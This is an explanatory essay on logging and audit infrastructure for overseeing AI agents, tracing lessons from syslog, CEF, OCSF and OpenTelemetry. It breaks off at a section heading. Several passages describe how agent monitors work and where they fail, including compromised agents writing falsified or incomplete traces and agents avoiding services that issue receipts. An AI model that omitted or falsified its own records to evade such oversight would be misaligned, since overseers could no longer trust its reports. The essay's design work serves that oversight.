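# What software observability standards teach about building oversight infrastructure for AI agents

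## What a record of an AI agent's actions contains and who wants it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and online services, with little supervision. Like other software, an agent can emit telemetry, which is data about its own behaviour as it runs, such as which steps it took, when, and with what result. The companies that run agents collect this data to find faults and keep costs down. Researchers and governments want some of it too, because an agent that spends money or sends messages can do harm that nobody notices for weeks, and a record may then be the only way to find out what happened. The formats that software makers agree on among themselves strongly affect whether outsiders can get these records and trust them.

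### One trip and who can see it

In a hypothetical case, a traveller asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel for under 500 euros, on a fare she can cancel. The agent calls an airline's booking system, a hotel site and a payment service, works for about forty seconds and reports success. A week later she tries to cancel and learns that the fare is non-refundable. Booking travel is an ordinary task for an agent. OpenAI's Operator, an opening example in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), was booking flights through a web browser in January 2025.

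The company that runs the agent and offers it to her, its deployer, might hold a record like this:

```
book trip                                  0.0–41.2 s
  plan the trip (model call)               0.1–6.0 s
  airline: search fares                    6.1–16.1 s   result: timed out
  airline: search fares                   16.2–18.9 s   result: 14 fares
  choose fare and hotel (model call)      19.0–27.5 s
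  airline: book seat                      27.6–31.0 s   price: 240 EUR
  hotel site: reserve room                31.1–35.4 s   price: 218 EUR
  payment service: charge card            35.5–40.8 s   amount: 458 EUR
```

Each line is a span, one timed step. The whole is a trace, the record of one request across all the programs it touches. Named values such as the price are fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry, calls them attributes. It also gives every span the identifiers of its trace and its parent span, so that software can rebuild the tree from records that several machines sent separately. A log is a simpler sequence of time-stamped records of single events, such as "card charged, 458 EUR". According to OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, logs on their own usually lack context, such as where in the program a call came from.

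Somebody has to write instrumentation, the code that makes a program emit telemetry. Storing the results costs money, so many operators use sampling, keeping only a fraction of the records. A deployer that keeps one trace in twenty has probably discarded the trace of this trip. An audit trail is a record that may contain the same lines as the trace above, but it must also let someone other than its maker check later who did what and when.

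The deployer has the fullest view because it runs the agent. It can see the traveller's instruction, the model's outputs and every reply from the three services, though it may choose not to store them. If it rents the underlying model from another company, that company also receives the data. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) notes that users and application makers often expect privacy from the model's host, but that the host may still process usage data anonymously for safety or commercial reasons.

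The airline sees two searches and a purchase. It doesn't know about the hotel or the request for a fare she could cancel, and it may not know that its customer was software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, using public documents and correspondence with developers. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven published a stable name and IP address range that websites could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. One, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically so that websites could confirm where they came from.

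The traveller has her confirmation emails and whatever the deployer chose to show her on screen. In the same index, ten agents provided detailed traces of their actions, and six provided summarised reasoning without detailed traces. Kolt compares the traveller's position to a familiar one in economics and law, where a person delegates work to someone who knows more than she does about how it is going.

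A regulator sees nothing by default. To reconstruct the trip, it would have to find out which four companies took part, ask each for its records, and match those records without a shared identifier for the agent.

### The three measures of 2024

Developers were already logging what their agents did when *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) introduced the current idea of using such information as a foundation for public oversight. The paper defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and describes three ways to get it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

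The case for these records starts with the fact that an agent can take several consequential actions before a human looks at them. Its effects can also be slow and spread out. Chan and colleagues imagine a hiring agent that screens résumés, interviews candidates, decides whom to hire and then assesses those hires; a bias in such a system might become apparent only when someone compares many companies over a long period. Agents may start further agents, or interact with other companies' agents in ways that no single deployer can observe. Testing before release misses much of this, because users and deployers later connect the system to tools and data that the testers never saw.

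An agent identifier shows other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one. It could be a watermark on an image, or a header (a line of text sent with the request) when an agent contacts an airline. Designers have to decide which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. They can also attach an "agent card" listing details such as the results of safety tests, the agent's goal and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. A bank could then refuse a request that lacks certain security guarantees. A regulator who hears of an agent running a financial scam could match the identifier on the transactions to a deployer and ask them to investigate or shut the agent down.

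Real-time monitoring runs automated checks while the agent works. It suits clear rules, such as spending caps, forbidden tools or leaks of sensitive data, because it has to decide immediately. In the Lisbon case, a monitor could easily have stopped a charge above 500 euros, but it could have caught the wrong fare only if someone had already turned the traveller's wish into a rule. Monitoring can also detect patterns across agents, such as prices that move together in a way that suggests collusion. It does not need to store anything, which matters to business customers who do not want a supplier keeping their data. Some cloud companies already offered terms that combined abuse monitoring with no logging or very brief logging.

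Activity logs record certain inputs and outputs of an agent, such as tool calls, reasoning and changes to its memory. Investigators can use them after an incident, and researchers can search them for behaviour that monitors were not set up to flag. Chan and colleagues suggest that both deployers and service providers could keep logs, because the deployer's may better show how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while the provider's may better show the effects of the tool itself. Harm can surface late, so the logs may have to be kept long after the agent stops running. How much detail they hold should depend on the risk of the activity.

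Almost as much of the paper is about what could go wrong. If agents do people's shopping, banking and correspondence, records about agents are also records about people. These may be easier to collect than older records about people because the activity passes through a handful of deployers, and either those deployers or a government could abuse that position. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how many records any party can obtain and how detailed they are. For instance, a statistics office might get totals, while an investigator could get named records after showing a compelling need.

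The other worry is that the most promising means of enforcement could concentrate power. Some people will run agents on rented or private hardware, with no deployer to keep records. Airlines and banks could still give everyone a reason to adopt an approved identifier by refusing to serve agents without one. But users would then feel strong pressure to choose agents from certified deployers, even if the logging was intrusive or the products didn't fit their needs. Oversight by the companies that rent out computing hardware has a similar flaw, because there are so few of them that monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

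Chan and colleagues suggest voluntary standards as a protection against that outcome. These would let people learn by experiment which measures are worth having before any are written into law. Free, open-source tools could let people who run their own agents attach valid identifiers without going through a large company. The model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates to websites and did much to spread encrypted browsing. Chan and colleagues concede that voluntary standards might not reveal malicious use and might never reach everyone. They do not recommend immediately adopting any of the three measures, and ask for more work first on how to limit the damage.

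### Telemetry and audit trails

The Lisbon trace is telemetry that the deployer collected for its own purposes. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* lists the usual purposes as monitoring, troubleshooting and, for agents, feeding the data into evaluation tools to improve quality. The post also gives a commercial reason for a shared format, which is that customers want to avoid lock-in to one vendor's tools. None of these uses requires an outsider to believe the record, and a deployer has little to gain from deceiving itself about problems such as slow airline searches.

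An audit trail serves a reader who may not trust the operator. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, asks for a trail that is "independently verifiable" and sufficient to reconstruct a transaction from start to finish. Official usage is looser. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives one definition of "audit log" that requires only a chronological record of system activities and another that requires documentary evidence of specific events. A vendor can therefore sell telemetry with a longer storage period as an "audit log".

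The two purposes lead to different engineering. OpenTelemetry advises that its software libraries should not block the application by default or use unlimited memory. When those aims conflict with keeping all the data, the library should let the user choose between keeping everything, which uses a lot of resources, and dropping some data under heavy load, with a warning when the loss begins and ends. This is sensible for an operator, who doesn't want a booking to fail because a monitoring server is slow. An audit trail may need the opposite rule, so that the agent doesn't charge the card until the record is safely written.

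Making an agent wait for a check at each step need not slow it down much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy before it runs, and produces signed records of the calls. Interception and checking added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while the model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Some of the researchers built the program themselves, and they tested it on curated examples rather than a busy commercial service, but the added delay was far shorter than the model's typical response time.

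The contents of the record are a harder problem than speed. Nian and colleagues divide an audit into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. They prove a small proposition about compliance. Let π be a rule that a machine can check, and let F be the set of fields needed to check it. If even one field in F is missing from every recorded step that could bear on the rule, the verdict is ⊥, undecidable, rather than "comply" or "violate". They acknowledge that the result is not deep, but it is easy to overlook that collecting more data without the missing field does not help. The Lisbon trace records the seat's price but not the fare's conditions, so neither it nor any number of traces in the same format can settle the traveller's complaint.

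People who rely on a record also need to be able to trust it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) says that ordinary observability tools assume "a single party that both produces and consumes telemetry" and logs that this party can alter. The usual remedy is to make the record tamper-evident. Each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks every link after it. Publishing a hash of the whole batch somewhere the operator cannot edit then makes later changes to the batch detectable. These measures protect existing entries but cannot reveal steps that the deployer left out or recorded falsely in the first place. *AUDITA* (2026) finds both weaknesses in current agent telemetry, because no field ties a span to a party who signs for it and nothing proves that a trace is complete.

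*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) attributes the problem to agents recording their own actions. If an agent is faulty or compromised, the code that misbehaves also writes the trace. Figuera proposes that the services write the record instead. The airline would sign a receipt for the booking with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and post it to a public log. The receipt would hold fingerprints of the request and the reply rather than their text, so the traveller would still need a copy of the booking terms to compare. But the traveller's evidence would come from a company that the deployer does not control. Figuera acknowledges that an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, that services can collude with the operator, and that no service currently has a reason to issue receipts.

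Official guidance has mostly left record-keeping to the parties whose conduct the record would document. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes auditability a principle and recommends that developers build the logging, that deployers protect it from tampering, and that whoever coordinates several agents keep their audit trails coherent.

What a good record should contain is fairly well understood, but getting companies to produce one is difficult. Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues studied, 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, a voluntary standard for connecting agents to tools. Only one signed its requests, although a published standard for signing was also available. The likely reason is that connecting to tools makes an agent more useful to the company selling it, whereas signing mostly helps the websites that receive the requests.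 Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Stein and colleagues add that voluntary cooperation with governments depends on goodwill, which may skew the sample towards the companies most willing to talk.

It is hard to make a voluntary standard both widely used and trustworthy. A format with few required fields is easy to adopt, but it also lets a deployer leave out a value that an investigator needs. Similar trade-offs arise over how long old versions stay valid alongside new ones and how easily others can add their own fields. Makers of ordinary software have been making these trade-offs since the 1980s.

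## Syslog and the attempts to give it structure

Programs use syslog to send short event messages to a shared log, on their own machine or on another one. Eric Allman wrote it at the University of California, Berkeley, around 1980, as a side project of the mail program that became Sendmail. Allman recalls in *Sendmail* that before syslog, every program that needed a log wrote to its own file, and these files were scattered around the disk. In *Mailer History*, Allman (2024) adds that he made syslog generic so that other services could use it.

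Syslog took a few years to spread beyond Sendmail. Reed (2018), in *syslog (was Re: daemons are not to be exorcised)*, traced its spread through Berkeley's releases of Unix. A manual page for an early version of the logging function is dated 31 December 1979. In the test release 4.1c, Reed found no program outside Sendmail that used syslog, and syslog's documentation had it listening on port 2222 "for no good reason". By release 4.3, in 1986, the printing, remote login and name services all used it, and the command for setting the clock logged the name of whoever had set it.

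Makers of routers, switches and printers then built syslog into their products, although nobody had published a specification. *The BSD syslog Protocol* (Lonvick, 2001) attributes much of this spread to simplicity. An engineer could add syslog to a printer without coordinating with anyone, because a device can start sending messages before a receiver is set up, and the receiver sends no acknowledgement and needs no advance description of the messages.

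Allman designed syslog messages for people to read, and he now says the one thing he would change is to make them easier for programs to parse, because "I failed to predict the existence of log monitoring". He has a similar regret about Sendmail's configuration file. He knew its syntax needed work when perhaps a few hundred installations existed, but he left it alone to spare those users the trouble, and he now thinks a little early disruption would have been worth it. A stricter format for syslog would also have been easy to introduce before other programs and hardware makers adopted it.

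### What counted as a valid message

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards in a numbered series called RFCs, held a meeting in 1997 about a universal logging format, but no standard resulted. In 2001 Lonvick wrote RFC 3164, which describes the "observed behavior" of syslog programs. The IETF published it as an informational document, so developers are not required to follow it.

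RFC 3164 does recommend a layout: a priority number in angle brackets, a time, a host name (the name of the sending machine), a tag naming the program, and free text. But a receiver has to treat anything that arrives on port 514, the network port assigned to syslog, as a syslog message. One of Lonvick's examples of a valid message reads, in full, "Use the BFG!", which is a reference to a gun in a video game. It has no priority, time or sender. If a relay (a machine that passes messages on) receives it, the relay has to fill in the missing parts before forwarding it:

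```
<13>Feb  5 17:32:18 10.0.0.99 Use the BFG!
```

The 13 is a default priority, the time comes from the relay's clock, and the relay used an address because it had no name for the device. Anyone who reads the log later sees a well-formed record and cannot tell from it that the relay, rather than the original device, supplied all three values.

A device could also cause trouble by sending more than the layout allowed for. Another of Lonvick's examples has a time zone and a year after the time, "CST 1987", and a program following the recommended layout would read "CST" as the machine's name. The additions were useful because the recommended time format has neither a year nor a time zone. Administrators who kept logs for years wrote scripts to add the year to each stored record, or occasionally inserted a record containing only the year, but neither method recovered the time zone.

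Receivers also didn't have to check that a message came from the machine it named. Lonvick describes an attacker who stops a critical process and then sends a forged message reporting that it has restarted. The administrators read the log, believe the problem has fixed itself, and don't look further.

### Guessing at a host name

Rainer Gerhards develops rsyslog, a widely used open-source program that receives and stores syslog messages. Users regularly complained to him that it had misread one. Gerhards (2008), in *syslog parsing in rsyslog*, answers them with this example:

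```
<144>Tue Sep 23 11:40:01 taghost sample message
```

After the time, the recommended layout has a host name, then a tag, then the text. Many devices leave out the host name, and the word "taghost" would be legal as either a host name or a tag. There are two ways to read the line:

| | Host name | Tag | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host name present | taghost | sample | message |
| Host name left out | (none) | taghost | sample message |

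Gerhards thinks a person would choose the second reading. A program has no basis for choosing, because both cases produce exactly the same characters. If it uses the first reading, it files the event under a machine that does not exist, and an investigator who searches for the real machine will not find the event.

More parsing rules help with some messages. Gerhards had just received a query about a device from a mainstream vendor whose messages began with a priority and then "[ERROR]", followed by the name of a source file. A square bracket cannot appear in a valid time or host name, so a parser could infer that both were missing. But neither the parser nor Gerhards could determine whether "[ERROR]" was a tag or the start of the text. A rule written for this device would also not help with another device that formats its messages differently.

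His preferred remedy is to reconfigure the device. Failing that, the receiver can ignore the origin and time given in the message and store the address it came from and the time it arrived. This works when the device connects directly, but if the message came through a relay, the address is the relay's. Later versions of rsyslog accept custom parsers, which are small programs written for one product's messages. The people who received the logs therefore had to do the small amount of work that each product's maker had skipped.

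Gerhards also complains that vendors advertised compliance with RFC 3164. The document contains no requirements to comply with, so the claim gave buyers very little information. He admits that rsyslog's own documentation used the phrase as shorthand for the recommended layout.

### The 2009 format, field by field

The IETF published a real standard, RFC 5424, in March 2009, with Gerhards as its author. Research for it had turned up very little that syslog programs on different platforms had in common. Gerhards (2009), in *The Syslog Protocol*, reports that the only thing they all agreed on was the number in angle brackets at the start. The new format kept that number and gave everything after it a fixed order. A door controller might send this, on a single line:

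```
<165>1 2026-03-14T09:26:53.589Z gate7.example.com doorctl 8710 OPEN [visit@32473 badge="4471" zone="lab"] Door opened
```

| Part | Value in the example | May the sender leave it empty? |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | `<165>` | No |
| Version of the format | `1` | No |
| Time | `2026-03-14T09:26:53.589Z` | Yes, with a dash, if it has no access to a clock |
| Host name | `gate7.example.com` | Yes, with a dash, if it cannot find its own name |
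| Application name | `doorctl` | Yes, with a dash |
| Process identifier | `8710` | Yes, with a dash |
| Message type | `OPEN` | Yes, with a dash |
| Structured data | `[visit@32473 …]` | Yes, with a dash |
| Free text | `Door opened` | Yes, by omitting it |

The priority combines two values, facility and severity, in one number. The facility is a code from 0 to 23 for the kind of program that sent the message. Code 0 is the core of the operating system, 2 is mail, and 16 to 23 are for local use. The severity runs from 0 for an emergency to 7 for debugging detail. The sender multiplies the facility by 8 and adds the severity. The door controller uses facility 20, one of the local codes, and severity 5, "normal but significant", so its priority is 20 × 8 + 5 = 165. A receiver divides 165 by 8 to get the facility, 20, and the remainder is the severity, 5. Gerhards warns receivers not to assume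 that two senders mean the same thing by a given severity.

The time now includes the year and the time zone, and can be precise to a millionth of a second. The preferred host name is the full internet name, followed by a permanent address, a short name, a temporary address and, if none of these is available, a dash. The process identifier has almost no agreed meaning, except that a change in it indicates a break in the reporting. A mail server might put a transaction number in this field so that a reader can group related messages.

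The dash is how the standard accommodates devices that don't know something. Gerhards was thinking of very simple equipment, such as a device without a clock, and conceded that people could argue about whether such devices still existed. The effect is that this message satisfies the grammar:

```
<165>1 - - - - - -
```

A valid syslog message can consist of only a priority, a version number and six dashes. The standard discourages this by saying that a device *should* send the time if it has a clock and its name if it can find it. But "should" in an IETF standard permits exceptions, and a receiver cannot check whether one applies. For the application name, "a local policy decision" is among the acceptable reasons for a dash, so a receiver cannot tell whether the device was unable to supply the name or its owner chose to withhold it. An investigator examining an AI agent's record would have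 the same difficulty if a deployer could put a dash in place of the user's instruction or a tool's name.

### Structured data and private names

The main addition of 2009 is the text in square brackets in the door controller's message. Each pair of brackets contains a name followed by labelled values, so a program can find the badge number without interpreting an English sentence. The name also determines what the labels mean, so a "zone" inside `visit@32473` is unrelated to a "zone" inside another element.

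Names come in two kinds. A plain name with no @ sign has to go through IETF review and into a public register kept by the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). The standard registered three to begin with:

- `timeQuality` describes how far to trust the sender's clock. A sender can report that it has synchronised its clock and that the error is at most 60,000,000 microseconds, or one minute.
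- `origin` identifies the software and its maker.
- `meta` can hold a sequence number, which rises by one with each message and so exposes gaps.

All three are optional, including every value inside them.

Anyone can create the other kind of name by adding an @ sign and an enterprise number, which IANA assigns to organisations. Two companies can both invent an element called `visit` without a clash, because their numbers differ, and neither needs permission from the IETF or the other company. In the Lisbon case, the deployer could have added `[fare@32473 refundable="no"]` to its record of the booking as soon as it thought of it, which would have settled the traveller's complaint. The number 32473 is reserved for examples in documentation.

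Private names are easy for the sender to create, but the receiver has to find out what they mean. A program can split `refundable="no"` into a label and a value, but it needs the company's documentation to know what the label covers. Another travel company might record the same fact as `cancel="none"`. RFC 5424 contains no procedure for turning a popular private name into a shared one, apart from proposing a new registered name from scratch.

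It does, however, forbid anyone from changing the meaning of an element or label once it has been defined. A new meaning requires a new name, and the old name stays as it was. People may still add optional labels to an existing element. A program written in 2009 can therefore read the elements it knows in a message sent today, and old archives keep their original meaning.

### Old and new messages on one network

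Nobody could replace every router and printer at once, so the new format had to work alongside the old one. It kept the priority number at the front, so old receivers could still sort new messages by facility and severity, even if the rest looked like free text. New receivers could tell the formats apart by the character after the priority number's closing bracket, which is the version number, 1, in the new format and the start of a month name in the old recommended layout. The version number has to go up whenever anyone adds, removes or redefines a field in the header, the part before the structured data.

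While the standard was still a draft, rsyslog included a trial implementation, and the notes on it list what went wrong. The first finding was that a single receiver had to accept both formats and tell them apart automatically, because the new one would otherwise be much harder to deploy. This was easy. A basic parser for the new format took about two hours to write, and supplying substitutes for fields that old messages lacked took two more. The IETF kept the version number at the front of the message, as recommended in the notes.

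The draft also told receivers to discard malformed messages. The notes predict that developers would ignore this rule, because administrators want to see every message that arrives, including malformed ones. The plan for rsyslog was to flag such messages and let users filter them. The finished standard is lenient about badly formed structured data. A receiver *may* ignore it, and a relay must pass it on unchanged. This leniency also lets mistakes survive. For example, if a sender puts a space between two bracketed elements, the standard treats the second as free text, and searches of the structured data miss its values.

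Relays often have to translate between the formats, which loses some information. When a relay converts a message from the new format to the old one, it drops the year and time zone and turns the structured data into ordinary text. In the other direction, it adds the current year and may add its own time zone. According to the rsyslog notes, a message written just before midnight on 31 December and read just after would get the wrong year. This error is rare and mostly harmless, but the translated message looks just as precise as one whose sender supplied the year.

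### Reliable delivery and signatures

Early syslog sent messages over UDP, which can lose a message without the sender or receiver noticing. The IETF published its first remedy three months after RFC 3164. *Reliable Delivery for syslog* (RFC 3195; New and Rose, 2001) ran syslog over BEEP, a general-purpose framework that guarantees messages arrive in order and can encrypt them. It offered a version called RAW, which kept the old message format, and one called COOKED, in which entries had labelled fields and the receiver acknowledged each entry. COOKED could also record which relays an entry had passed through and what security had applied along the way.

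RFC 3195 offered much of what an auditor would want, but hardly anyone adopted it. By 2008 Gerhards could find "virtually no" implementations and considered the standard a failure. According to rsyslog's *RFC 3195*, it never gained any practical importance, and servers that supported it were hard to find. A proposed revision, the IETF's *Reliable Delivery for syslog*, would have replaced both RAW and COOKED with a new design, but the draft expired. RFC 3195 probably failed because it was harder to implement than old syslog. Old syslog needed a few lines of code, while RFC 3195 needed a BEEP library, and developers were already arguing in 2002 about whether the available libraries were too heavy.

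In the meantime, developers had started sending the old messages over TCP, which web pages and email also use. Gerhards and Lonvick (2011), in *Transmission of Syslog Messages over TCP*, describe this practice as widespread for many years and "quite interoperable", despite having no standard. The IETF approved their description in 2012 but gave it the status "Historic" (*Protocol Action*, 2012), because the IETF's leadership did not want to recommend a transport without strong security. Developers kept using TCP. The project behind syslog-ng, a rival to rsyslog, warns of several incompatible ways to mark where one message ends and the next begins. With the wrong setting, syslog-ng's receiver reports an invalid header and closes the connection.

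The officially preferred transport is TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic. Every implementation of RFC 5424 must support TLS, but the standard only recommends that operators use it. TLS also protects a message only while it travels between two machines, so it does not prevent the owner of the receiving machine from editing the file afterwards.

Signed messages address that problem. *Signed Syslog Messages* (RFC 5848; Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) describes a scheme in which the sender keeps a hash of every message it sends. At intervals it also sends a signature block, an extra message that lists the recent hashes under a digital signature. The block gives the number of the first message it covers and how many messages it covers in total. If one block covers messages 101 to 109 and the next one received starts at 119, a block is missing and nine messages lack a signature. A separate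 counter goes up each time the sender restarts, which distinguishes one run from the next. Anyone with the sender's public key can check the stored log years later. Like the tamper-evident agent logs described earlier, the scheme cannot reveal an event that the program never reported.

Signing also requires the network to deliver messages unchanged. Altering a single character changes the hash, so the signature becomes useless if a relay translates a message into the old format or cuts off the end of a long one. RFC 5424 only requires receivers to accept messages of up to 480 bytes, and a signature block of that size would cover just nine ordinary messages. Kelsey and colleagues therefore require support for 2,048 bytes and advise against UDP. Translation and the low length requirement helped the 2009 format coexist with old equipment, but they made signing harder.

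Few developers implemented signed syslog messages. Schütte wrote signing code for NetBSD, a free version of Unix, in 2008, but he worked from a draft, and the final standard encodes signatures differently (*To implement RFC 5848 (Signed Syslog Messages)?*, 2011). In *Comments on syslog data model* (2014), a participant in IETF work on a common way to configure syslog suggested making signing an optional feature, since many applications did not support it. The IETF published the result in 2025 as *A YANG Data Model for Syslog Management*, which lets each product support only the features it is capable of. The list of optional features, reproduced by Netconf Central (2025), includes signed messages. It also includes structured data, which RFC 5424 had introduced sixteen years earlier.

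Developers also worked on these problems outside the IETF. The rsyslog project created RELP, a protocol that loses no messages when a connection breaks, although it may deliver a few twice. rsyslog's *RELP* acknowledges that the protocol is proprietary and that few other programs can use it. To detect tampering, rsyslog offers a module that signs the stored log file through a commercial service run by Guardtime. The module can detect deleted records and works even if relays alter messages along the way, but it protects messages only once they reach the file.

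Operators also accept losses for the sake of speed. rsyslog's notes on reliable logging estimate that a modest machine can handle 400,000 messages a second if it holds them briefly in memory. If it must first write each one safely to a spinning disk, the rate drops below 100, and a $5,000 solid-state card raises that only to about 4,000. Current machines would do much better than the old hardware in these estimates, but the notes explain why a busy server's operator would refuse full reliability for everything. Worse, Gerhards notes in the 2009 standard, a whole Unix system can come to a standstill if its logging program has to wait for a receiver that is not responding. His compromise, which OpenTelemetry also offers, is to drop messages deliberately and report the loss.

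An AI agent is a much easier case because it takes a few steps a minute rather than thousands a second, which is slow enough for the kind of check that Nian and colleagues timed.

### Which format people use

There seem to be no published measurements of how much syslog traffic uses the old format rather than the new one. syslog-ng's developers wrote in an undated guide that the "overwhelming majority" of users still had the old one. They are in a good position to know, but they give no figures. Gospodnetić (2015) announced in an online forum a one-question poll on the adoption of RFC 5424, but did not post the results there. One respondent said he used the old format and put JSON, a common notation for labelled values, in the free text.

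That reply describes a practical way around the problem. Old receivers carry the message as before, and a program at the far end that recognizes the JSON can read its labelled fields. The sender gets most of the benefit of structured data without waiting for anyone to upgrade. Even so, according to rsyslog's history of the field, the original Berkeley design has persisted for more than 40 years, and the later RFCs refined the message format while preserving the original meanings.

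### Three attempts at a shared vocabulary

JSON and RFC 5424's brackets both leave the choice of labels open. If one firewall writes `src` and another writes `source_address`, a program that compares their logs needs a translation table. Somebody has to maintain hundreds of these tables when there are hundreds of products.

In 2008 MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, proposed Common Event Expression (CEE), which had four parts. A dictionary and taxonomy would standardise field names and event types, so that every product would describe a failed login in the same words. A syntax would define how to write the event, and a transport part how to send it. The fourth part would recommend which events a product should log. This was more ambitious than the IETF's efforts, since RFC 5424 does not specify which events to log.

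Critics objected that CEE described several ways to encode an event, including XML and JSON, but required none of them. Two products could both follow it and still be unable to read each other's logs. Vendors also had little reason to adopt CEE's dictionary first, because it was useful only if other vendors adopted it too. Then the US government sponsor stopped funding the project, and MITRE ended the work while the detailed specifications were still in beta. It is impossible to know whether CEE would have spread with more time. Its most visible remnant is the marker `@cee:`, which some syslog programs, including rsyslog, recognise as a sign that the rest of the message is JSON.

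A company with a product to sell had more success with a smaller idea. ArcSight made software that collected security logs from many sources and searched them for attacks, so it had to cope with everybody's formats. Its Common Event Format (CEF) goes inside the text of an ordinary syslog message:

```
<134>Oct 11 22:14:15 gateway CEF:0|ExampleCo|Firewall|2.1|100|Connection blocked|5|src=192.0.2.10 dst=198.51.100.7 dpt=22
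```

Seven values follow the marker `CEF:` in a fixed order: the CEF version, the vendor, the product, the product's version, a code for the event type, a readable event name and a severity. The rest is a list of labelled values, for which ArcSight published a dictionary. In this message, `src` and `dst` are the connection's source and destination addresses, and `dpt` is the destination port. A syslog relay from the 1990s could forward the message without any support for CEF.

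CEF therefore required no new transport and no upgrade to the machines in between. Other firms also had a commercial reason to support it, since a firewall maker whose customers had bought ArcSight wanted its logs to work there. Competing log-analysis products, such as Microsoft's Sentinel, later added support for CEF. The format is weakest at handling values outside its dictionary. A vendor can put such a value in a numbered slot such as `cs1` and explain it in a companion field, `cs1Label`. But `cs1` may hold a rule name in one product and a virus name in another, so these new fields still need translation tables.

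The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is the current attempt to do what CEE's dictionary was meant to do. Amazon's cloud division, Splunk and other security companies announced it in August 2022, building on earlier work at Symantec, and it moved to the Linux Foundation in November 2024. OCSF sorts events into numbered classes and defines the fields of each class as required, recommended or optional. Authentication, for example, is class 3002, and logging on is activity 1 within it. Multiplying the class number by 100 and adding the activity number gives the event type, 300201. Syslog's priority number is calculated in much the same way. Companies can add their own fields and classes as extensions, and every event must include its schema version.

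Like CEE, OCSF does not require a particular encoding. This has mattered less for OCSF than for CEE, because OCSF's backers run large services that chose an encoding for their customers. Amazon's Security Lake, for instance, stores OCSF events in the Parquet file format, and anyone who uses the service has to use Parquet too. OCSF's funding also comes from companies that save money when logs arrive in a common form, so it does not depend on a single government sponsor.

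Much of the conversion to OCSF happens after a product has sent its log in some other format, often syslog or CEF. This makes adoption easier because the maker of an old firewall doesn't have to change anything, but the converter can only rearrange what the firewall recorded. When information is missing, many of OCSF's coded fields, including the required ones for severity and activity, accept 0, which means "unknown". An event can therefore have every required field filled in and still give an investigator about as little information as syslog's dashes do.

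## OpenTelemetry: how rival projects became one standard

OpenTelemetry's founders started with the code that produces telemetry inside a program, a step earlier than the converters that feed OCSF. The project covers traces, logs and metrics (numbers measured over time, such as requests per second).

Before 2019, each monitoring vendor maintained its own instrumentation libraries, and its customers' engineers added calls to them throughout their code. According to OpenTelemetry's account, a customer changing vendors had to replace the old vendor's libraries with the new vendor's.

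Tracing suffered most from this. In Grafana Labs' *The evolution of OpenTelemetry* (2026), OpenTelemetry co-founder Ted Young explains that one team can collect metrics on its own and benefit immediately, but tracing is useful only when every service a request passes through supports it. Few companies would do that much work if they expected to redo it for the next vendor. Young thinks tracing was therefore "dead on arrival" outside organisations like Google and Microsoft, whose engineering departments were large enough to justify the effort.

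### The merger of OpenTracing and OpenCensus

Two open-source projects set out to fix this. OpenTracing joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a non-profit that hosts shared infrastructure software, in October 2016. According to Josephsen (2019), OpenTracing gave engineers function calls to put in their code and let interchangeable "tracers" from other suppliers handle the data. Google released OpenCensus in 2018. According to Dynatrace's *What is OpenCensus?*, it grew out of an internal Google library. It came with a full implementation that also handled metrics.

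OpenTracing and OpenCensus were both vendor-neutral, but having two such projects partly recreated the old problem. The maintainer of a popular database library could support one and disappoint users of the other, or support neither. Ben Sigelman, a co-creator of OpenTracing, said in The Register's *Team OpenCensus or OpenTracing?* (2019) that some developers found the choice too confusing and did nothing. Sigelman and McLean wrote in *A brief history of OpenTelemetry (so far)* (2019) that the biggest problem with either project was "the fact that there were two of them".

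The leaders of OpenTracing and OpenCensus announced the merger in May 2019, with founding committee members from Google, LightStep, Microsoft and Uber. They had plenty of ideas for a fresh design but held off on them, and presented OpenTelemetry as the next major version of both projects. Flanders's *OpenTelemetry Overview & Backwards Compatibility of OpenTracing + OpenCensus* lists the goals for 2019, and the first three are all "Backwards-compatibility".

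Users of both projects got the same promises. The old code would become read-only by the end of 2019, the team would support it for two years after that, and software bridges would pass calls to the old library on to OpenTelemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Migrating from OpenTracing* explains that this lets engineers use old and new calls in the same program. A company could then convert its code a piece at a time.

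Retiring the old projects took years longer than expected. OpenTelemetry's *A Roadmap to Convergence* planned to match their features by September 2019 and retire them by November, but CNCF (2022) archived OpenTracing on 31 January 2022, and OpenCensus lasted until 31 July 2023. OpenTelemetry's *Sunsetting OpenCensus* announced the second date only once OpenTelemetry could do as much as OpenCensus in seven programming languages. People could still download OpenCensus afterwards, but nobody would fix its security holes, except in some Python packages that companies still used in production.

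The bridges lasted even longer. In March 2026, OpenTelemetry stopped requiring new implementations to include an OpenTracing bridge. According to OpenTelemetry's *Deprecating OpenTracing compatibility requirements*, the deprecated requirement will stay in the specification until at least March 2027, almost eight years after the merger. An insider writing in ITOps Times (2020) said the founders had expected the merger to set the effort back by a year.

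### Lowering the cost of joining

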